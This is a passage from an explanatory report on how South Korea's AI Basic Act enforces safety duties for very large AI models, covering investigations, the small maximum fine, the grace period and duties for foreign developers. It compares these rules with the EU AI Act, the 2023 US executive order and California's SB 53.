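The ministry's main tool against a developer that submits a false report, or none, is the fact-finding investigation under Article 40. Shin & Kim explain that the minister can open one after learning of or suspecting a breach, including a breach of the safety duties, or after receiving a report or complaint. Officials can visit the business and examine its books and documents. If they find a breach, the minister can order the business to stop or correct it. Under Article 43, a business that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), according to *The Basic AI Act*, Venture Square's guide for start-ups.

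Companies worried most about how easily an investigation could start. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported on a National Assembly hearing of 25 February 2025, where one concern was that a competitor could get officials sent to a company by filing a false report. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, acknowledged that the ministry had promised to use the power sparingly, but asked it not to infringe companies' rights. Two months later, at a meeting with the ministry, a start-up representative said that a single malicious complaint could destroy a company with no legal team. The ministry offered to write exceptions into the decree, but participants replied that exceptions without clear criteria would leave every decision to officials' discretion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation'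 Clause in AI Basic Act*.

The draft decree of September 2025 let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if someone had complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials' work. The ministry told Asia Business Daily that it had based the standards on existing laws about administrative investigations and civil petitions. Only the exception for bad complaints addresses the start-ups' worry, because a ministry that already has enough evidence can presumably issue an order without investigating first.

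Complaints are also a poor way to discover breaches of Article 32. Any user can see that an image has no label, but outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute, and they can't see whether its developer assessed the risks. A useful complaint would probably have to come from an employee.

### What the ministry can fine

*Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* is by Choi, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. It lists three breaches that carry a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying the minister's order. Article 32's safety duties are not on the list, so the ministry cannot fine a developer directly for breaching them.

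| Duty | First sanction for a breach | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance (Article 31) | Fine | At once |
| Label AI output (Article 31) | Order | After the business disobeys the order |
| Manage the risks of very large systems (Article 32) | Order | After the business disobeys the order |
| Manage the risks of high-impact AI (Article 34) | Order | After the business disobeys the order |
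| Appoint a domestic representative (Article 36) | Fine | At once |

Shin & Kim's February 2026 newsletter gives the same sanctions as the table for every row except Article 32, where it describes the duties but names no penalty. The Article 32 row is based on Choi's list and the scope of the investigation power.

PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that failing to label AI output could lead to a fine of up to 30 million won, but it didn't mention that an order must come before the fine. Cooley says refusing a government inspection can also lead to a fine. Choi lists only three breaches that carry fines, and Shin & Kim's newsletter doesn't mention a fine for refusing an inspection either, so Cooley is probably wrong. If so, the Act has a gap, because a developer could refuse to let officials inspect its training logs without being fined for the refusal itself.

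Suppose Garam, the fictional company from the earlier example, trains another model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, decides that the model poses no serious risk, and submits nothing. An engineer who disagrees complains to the ministry. Officials examine Garam's records and conclude that the model meets all three conditions. The minister then orders Garam to submit its results within 30 days. The ministry can fine Garam only if it ignores the order. Garam could also challenge the order in court, and such a case might well give a judge the first chance to interpret "state-of-the-art" and "broad and serious".

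An order works well enough for a missing document but badly for a breach that is already over. If Garam reports a leak of patients' records two weeks late, the ministry can order it to file the report, but once Garam has filed, the ministry has nothing left to order. The 24-hour deadline in the draft safety notice would therefore carry no fine of its own, even after the ministry made it binding. An order also cannot undo the release of a model whose risks nobody had assessed.

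### The size of the fine

The maximum fine of 30 million won is negligible for a developer big enough to fall under Article 32. By the earlier estimate of 140 million dollars, training with 10^26 FLOP costs roughly 7,000 times as much, so the fine would pay for about 21 minutes of a hundred-day run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls this approach to enforcement "moderate". Min, in the IAPP article, calls the sum nominal, which is more accurate for these companies.

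Park says the minister can order suspension as well as correction, and a developer that had to suspend a popular model in Korea would lose far more than 30 million won. But the penalty for disobeying such an order is still 30 million won, and Choi describes no further sanctions, such as a daily penalty or a power to block the service.

In practice, the ministry would have to rely on a developer's wish to stay on good terms with it. That may be enough for a company that sells to Korean banks and public bodies, since few of them would want a supplier that openly defies the government. It would have little influence on a developer that publishes its model's parameters and has no Korean customers to lose.

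The fine also goes to the state, so people harmed by a model receive none of it. 정준화 of the National Assembly's research service said at a November 2026 seminar, reported by 김동원, that legislators should consider how to connect the Act with existing compensation law and insurance. Claims for damages could easily exceed 30 million won. A developer's written risk assessment, or the lack of one, might then matter more as evidence in a lawsuit than as a filing with the ministry.

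### The grace period

The ministry is not imposing these fines yet. It has promised a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, so fines could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

The ministry widened the grace period between the first draft and the start of the Act. In September 2025 it said it would impose no fines during the period but could still investigate and issue corrective orders, Asia Business Daily reported. By January 2026 it had suspended investigations too. According to Shin & Kim's English newsletter, the ministry will hold back investigations, corrective orders and fines alike for a year or longer. Summaries that mention only fines, such as Cooley's, understate how much the ministry has suspended.

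Even during the grace period, the ministry will investigate when AI has caused a serious social problem, such as a death or a violation of human rights, but Shin & Kim describe such investigations as extremely exceptional. They don't explain whether the ministry could issue an order after one during the grace period, or fine a company that ignored the order. The ministry presumably kept at least the power to issue an order, because an investigation that could lead to neither an order nor a fine would be of little use.

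A breach of Article 32 would seldom qualify for investigation. A developer's failure to submit its results causes no deaths or visible violations of rights, at least until the model causes an accident. The duty to submit them is meant to let the ministry act before an accident, but in the first year the ministry would look into a developer's risk-management measures only after those measures had failed.

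Park presents the grace period as the ministry's own decision, and the Assembly did not vote for it. In April 2025 fourteen Assembly members, including Jeonga Hwang, introduced a bill to delay enforcement for three years, but it failed to win support in the science and ICT committee. That July the ministry denied reports that it had decided on a three-year deferral. It then achieved part of what a deferral would have done by announcing how it would use its own powers.

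The duties in Article 32 have been binding since 22 January 2026, and the ministry has only said that it will not enforce them yet. It could start enforcing them without asking the Assembly. A developer that should have submitted results in 2026 and did not would presumably still have to submit them in 2027, and the ministry could then order it to do so. A person suing the developer could also argue that it had broken the law, because a ministry's decision not to impose fines does not bind a private claimant.

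In September 2025 the ministry had not set an end date for the grace period, and an official said its length might differ by industry and company size. Min, who was reading the drafts at the time, described the grace period as "multi-year" and quoted the ministry as aiming for an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". As of early December 2026, seven weeks before the one-year minimum ends, the ministry does not appear to have announced an extension or an end date. None of the amendment bills that 안 described in August would change the fines or the grace period.

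The ministry may not be ready in January. Seoul Shinmun, a daily newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the government was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aimed to finish in January 2027, or in the first half of the year at the latest. The ministry would find it awkward to start fining companies while it was still rewriting the criteria. Article 32 has a similar problem, because the safety notice was still a draft in August. Without a final notice, the ministry could easily order a developer to submit missing results, but it would struggle to prove that a risk assessment was inadequate.

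### The argument over delay

Industry had asked for a longer grace period. At the hearing in February 2025, Park Seong-ho proposed starting with the parts of the Act that promote AI and phasing in the regulatory parts, with a grace period of two to three years. He argued that Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into practice, and that enforcing the regulations first could burden the whole industry. The grace period companies received was shorter, but after the change in January 2026 it covered nearly every action the ministry could take against them.

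On 1 September 2025, the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, publicly urged caution about any postponement. Park also cites two statements from a coalition of four civil-society groups, including the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. In the first, issued later that month, the coalition demanded protection for citizens affected by the risks of AI. In the second, issued the day after the Act took effect, the coalition accused the Act of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights.

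The argument against delay is that companies keep using AI during a grace period. A hiring program that wrongly rejects applicants, for example, continues to harm them while its maker prepares. But a company can't do much to prepare if it can't tell whether the law covers its product, and the definition of high-impact AI has left many companies unsure.

This defence of delay is much weaker for Article 32. The few companies that can train a model with 10^26 FLOP have lawyers and safety teams, and they already receive an order as a warning before any fine, so suspending fines changes very little for them. Suspending investigations does harm, because the ministry has given up a year of learning how developers count their compute and judge the risk condition. It could have done this without punishing anybody, as it originally planned.

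### Developers outside Korea

Since the largest known training runs are American, Article 32 will have little effect unless the ministry can enforce it abroad. The Act applies to conduct in other countries that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. A model trained in Texas can therefore fall under Article 32 if its developer offers it in Korea.

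A foreign AI business with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four tests:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about 680 million dollars);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about 7 million dollars);
- it had an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year;
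- it has already had to pay a fine under the Act.

Shin & Kim limit the last test to fines for disobeying a corrective order, while Park refers to fines under the Act in general.

A company has to meet only one of these thresholds to need a representative in Korea, and almost any company that sells access to a model above 10^26 FLOP would have 7 million dollars of AI revenue. Min argues that the thresholds spare all but the largest technology companies, which would be true if the 1 trillion won test were the only one. The most likely exception is a new or non-commercial developer that gives its model away. It would need no representative, but it would still have the duties of Article 32 if the Act applied to it.

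The representative can be a company or a law firm based in Korea. Shin & Kim list three tasks for the role: submitting the results of the safety measures for very large systems, asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the safety measures for high-impact systems. These tasks are narrower than assuming responsibility, which is how Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the role.

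One of the representative's three tasks therefore concerns Article 32, and the ministry has somebody in Seoul to ask when results are missing. An investigation would be harder, because officials can visit a law firm in Seoul, but the training logs and test results are with the developer in California, and the three tasks don't include handing them over. The ministry would depend on the developer's cooperation, with a fine of 30 million won as its last resort.

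The penalties are also, oddly, stricter about a missing representative than about missing safety results. Once the grace period ends, the ministry will be able to fine a foreign developer immediately for having no representative to submit its results. If the developer has a representative but no results, the ministry will have to issue an order and wait before it can impose a fine.

### The first year in numbers

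The ministry does not appear to have announced any investigation, order or fine under the Act so far, as one would expect during the grace period. The best public record of the first year comes from the work of the ministry's support desk, which 윤's article says is at the Korea AI and Software Industry Association, an industry body.

| Subject of online enquiries, to late September 2026 | Number | Share |
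|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 212 | 46% |
| High-impact AI | 117 | 25% |
| Everything else | 132 | 29% |
| Total | 461 | 100% |

The first two counts and the total come from the Electronic Times, which gives no figure for Article 32. Questions about high-impact AI were the second most common kind, so fewer than 117 questions concerned the safety duties. The true number is probably close to zero, because the companies with most reason to ask are a few large foreign developers, which are more likely to consult their own lawyers or the ministry directly than to fill in an online form.

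## How the Korean number compares with those of the EU and the United States

The Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the American one and is ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, though some summaries wrongly say that it mirrors the European figure. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean law as following in the footsteps of the EU AI Act. That is fair as a description of the general approach, since both laws tie duties to risk.

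At the chip price assumed earlier, training at the European threshold costs about 14 million dollars. Several models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list fall between the two thresholds, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus.

Asia News Network made a different mistake when the Act took effect, reporting that the EU regulates AI by its application, in fields such as health care and hiring, while Korea uses technical thresholds such as training compute. The EU does both, because its rules on high-risk systems depend on how people use them, much like Korea's rules on high-impact AI, and a separate chapter on general-purpose models contains the compute threshold.

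### What happens at 10^25 in the EU

The EU places its heaviest duties for models on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models.

Under the current text of *Article 51* on the European Commission's website, a general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can rebut this with other evidence. In Korea, the compute threshold is a separate requirement, so a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP falls below it even if it meets every other criterion.

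*Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. A developer planning to use 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would therefore notify the Commission by about the second week of training. In Korea, the developer's three months would start only when it decided that its system met all three conditions, which might be after training had ended.

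The notice must state the compute to two significant figures and explain the method. An estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, which is sensible because developers calculate the figure before training.

A developer can argue in its notice to the European Commission that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them, and the developer bears the burden of proof. The duties apply until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the argument. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. If a model could help someone make a weapon but the developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission treats the refusal as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. Korea's decree doesn't settle whether safeguards count, so a Korean developer could argue that good ones keep its model below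 the level of "broad and serious" effects.

BSA asked the Korean ministry for a comparable procedure and did not get one. The European procedure requires some paperwork from the developer, but it ends in a decision with reasons. The regulator also learns about every large general-purpose model whose developer obeys the law, including those that turn out to be exempt. The Korean ministry hears only from developers that have decided they are covered.

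The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The designation power covers the distilled and unusually efficient models that Korea's test misses, and Kim Sung-won's bill would give the Korean state a similar power. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, whereas Article 32 of the Korean Act requires no publication.

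### Counting compute and modifying models

The Commission's guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the guidelines clarify several points that Korea's draft safety notice leaves unresolved.

Their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 pieces of synthetic text and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the text is publicly accessible. If it merges models, it counts the compute used to train the parameters it combined. It can leave out compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments that added only to its researchers' knowledge, and for training a teacher model used for distillation.

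In the earlier distillation example, the student model's total under these rules would be 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer kept the teacher's text private. That is about five times the European threshold and about half the Korean one.

The two systems differ most when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission treats the modifying company as the provider (the EU's term for the responsible developer) if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

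| Case | Korea, if the other two conditions are met | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A company adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^25 | The modifying company has all the duties; the original developer has none | Both have duties, because the original was above 10^25 and the modification is 37.5 percent of it |
| A company adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 | The modifying company has all the duties | The modifying company has none, because it added only 6 percent; the developer it got the model from is still covered |

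The European results are much more sensible in both cases, because the company that did most of the training always remains responsible. This is partly because the European threshold is lower. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is already well above it, so no company becomes responsible for the model by adding the last few percent of training compute.

The European rule can also give odd results. If a company modifies a model in the systemic-risk class and neither knows nor can estimate how much compute went into the original, it must use a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as its limit. In the table's second case, 6 × 10^24 is above that limit, so the company would have duties if it didn't know the original total but none if it did. Still, a company can apply the European test with the information it has, which it can't always do in Korea.

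In the EU, a company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes, and BSA has asked Korea for a similar rule. But a company that substantially modifies a model in the systemic-risk class takes on the full safety duties.

### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The EU also gave developers a year without penalties but, unlike Korea, set the end date in law. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

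Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion dollars, the limit is 300 million dollars, about 15,000 times the Korean maximum. The Commission can fine a developer for a breach without first issuing an order. It can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or for refusing access to a model the Commission wants to test.

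The European Commission has so far preferred technical discussions with developers to formal enforcement. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, calls such discussions its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It keeps its formal powers, which include having a model withdrawn from the market, for cases where discussion fails. Most of the developers concerned have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice.

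On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, the AI Office took the first formal step by sending requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer yet.

Staffing may limit what the EU AI Office can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Thirty-six people can read notifications and ask questions, but they would struggle to test every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

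The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU published in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Summaries that speak of Europe "delaying the AI Act" usually mean this change. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to the compute threshold, the notification procedure or the fines for model developers.

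### Pressure to raise the European number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. It can do so by a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers in the law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

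By April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called it outdated and reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The threshold was still the same when enforcement began.

There is a good argument for keeping the EU's threshold at 10^25. If the EU adopted Korea's number, its presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, and the Commission would have to designate them one at a time. The lower threshold covers more models that pose no unusual risk, but their developers can apply for an exemption.

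Korean companies are also much closer to the European threshold than to the Korean one. A model trained with less than four times the compute of LG's EXAONE 4.0 would reach it, and the six-month run on 1,000 B200 chips described earlier would exceed it. A Korean developer that offers its models in Europe could therefore have safety duties there well before it has any under Article 32.

Korea's AI Safety Institute wrote its guide to the European code of practice, *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, partly for such companies. In it, Chio, Song and colleagues warn that the two laws differ in their definitions, application and scope of duties. The guidebook's list of signatories to the European code does not include SK Telecom, LG, Upstage or Naver.

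### The American order of 2023

The United States used the 10^26 threshold first, but attached much lighter requirements to it. Under Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, the measures protecting it and the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests. The order did not require these companies to reduce the risks they found or to delay a release.

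The American reporting rule also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The Korean act has no equivalent. A biological model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have come under the American rule, but it uses only a hundredth of the compute needed to come under Article 32, even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

The order also covered large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations *per second*. It therefore used both a total number of operations and a speed, which may partly explain why several accounts of the Korean rule give the wrong unit.

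President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Korea promulgated the AI Basic Act the next day. No federal law or regulation appears to have replaced the reporting rule by early December 2026. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the federal debate over such rules as stalled, and states have acted instead.

### California's two levels of duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total is cumulative, as in Korea, and includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an existing model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained or begun to train such a model.

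The law then divides these developers by revenue, but all of them must publish a transparency report for a new model. The report's contents include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Korea's draft notice would apply the 24-hour deadline to every incident.

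Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments in their transparency reports. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. These figures are much easier to apply than Korea's "broad and serious effects", but they serve a different purpose, since they determine what a large developer must assess rather than whether it has duties at all.

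The state's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars per violation from a large developer. Smaller frontier developers face no such penalty, so their compliance depends heavily on goodwill. The revenue test makes sense for written frameworks and audits, which cost money. But revenue is a poor indicator of danger, because a well-funded start-up with no sales can train a model as capable as a large company's.

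California relies more on public scrutiny than Korea or the EU does. Researchers and journalists can read a developer's framework and point out when the developer doesn't follow it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26.

### The rules side by side

| | South Korea | European Union | US order of 2023 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
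| Number | At least 10^26 | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Legal effect | Safety duties, if the system meets the other conditions | Presumption of systemic risk, which brings notification and safety duties | Reports to the federal government | Public transparency reports and incident reports; safety frameworks for large developers |
| Other conditions | State-of-the-art technology; risk of broad and serious effects | General-purpose model; the developer can rebut the presumption | None | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
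| Who can revise the number | The government, by decree | The Commission, by delegated act | The Secretary of Commerce | The state legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a business disobeys an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the order itself | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| In force | 22 January 2026; no fines before 22 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

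### Three models under three laws

Suppose a developer with 2 billion dollars in annual revenue offers three chatbots in Korea, the EU and California. All three are general-purpose models that could cause broad and serious harm if misused. The first two use state-of-the-art technology. The third took a great deal of compute to train, but its methods are several years old and newer models outperform it.

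| Model | Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | Notification and safety duties | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | All duties under Article 32 | Notification and safety duties | Transparency report, safety framework, incident reports |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, not state of the art | No duties, if the developer's own judgement is right | Notification and safety duties, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Transparency report, safety framework, incident reports |

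Only the EU covers the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This row probably matters most in practice, because many of the capable models of 2026 may be trained with about this much compute. The developer could try to rebut the EU's presumption, but would fail if the model performed as well as the best ones on the market.

All three laws cover a state-of-the-art model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer could reuse most of its risk assessment but would have to send it to different readers at different times. It would tell the Commission about the model around the start of training, the Californian public at release, and the Korean ministry up to three months after deciding that the model qualified.

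Korea treats the outdated model differently from the EU and California. In Korea, the developer can decide for itself that the technology condition exempts the model, and doesn't have to tell anyone. In the EU, it has to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. Benchmark results would support its argument, but the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it twentyfold. California has no exemption for old technology, so the developer has the same duties as for the newer model.

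The European and Korean tests would also give different results if a model built with old methods still performed excellently. The Korean condition concerns the technology in the system, so the developer could still claim the exemption. The EU would keep the model in the class because its test is based on what the model can do. The European test is better because a model's abilities affect users and victims regardless of the methods that produced them.

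For a developer with only 100 million dollars in revenue, the Californian column would list just the transparency and incident reports, and the other two columns would stay the same.

### Whether Korea was first

The dates don't support a strong version of the claim that Korea was the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI. Asia News Network reported that it was the first, and Korean officials said much the same.

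The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, six months before South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. European developers of models with systemic risk had to assess and reduce those risks from 2 August 2025, more than five months before Article 32 of the Korean act applied. California's governor signed SB 53 nine months after the Assembly's vote, but the law took effect three weeks before Korea's.

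The claim holds only if "country" excludes both the EU, which is a union of states, and California, which is a US state. Even then it is doubtful, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so France and Germany had binding safety duties for these models in August 2025.

Park's description of the Act as the first horizontal AI law to take full effect is easier to defend. The EU's rules on frontier models came first, but the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems. Korea put its rules on high-impact AI, generative AI and very large systems into force on the same day.

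South Korea was not the first to enforce safety duties. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since 1 January 2026, and the EU's AI Office began using its formal powers that August. The Korean ministry's grace period was still running in early December 2026, and officials had said in January that they might extend it, depending on the market and how international standards develop.
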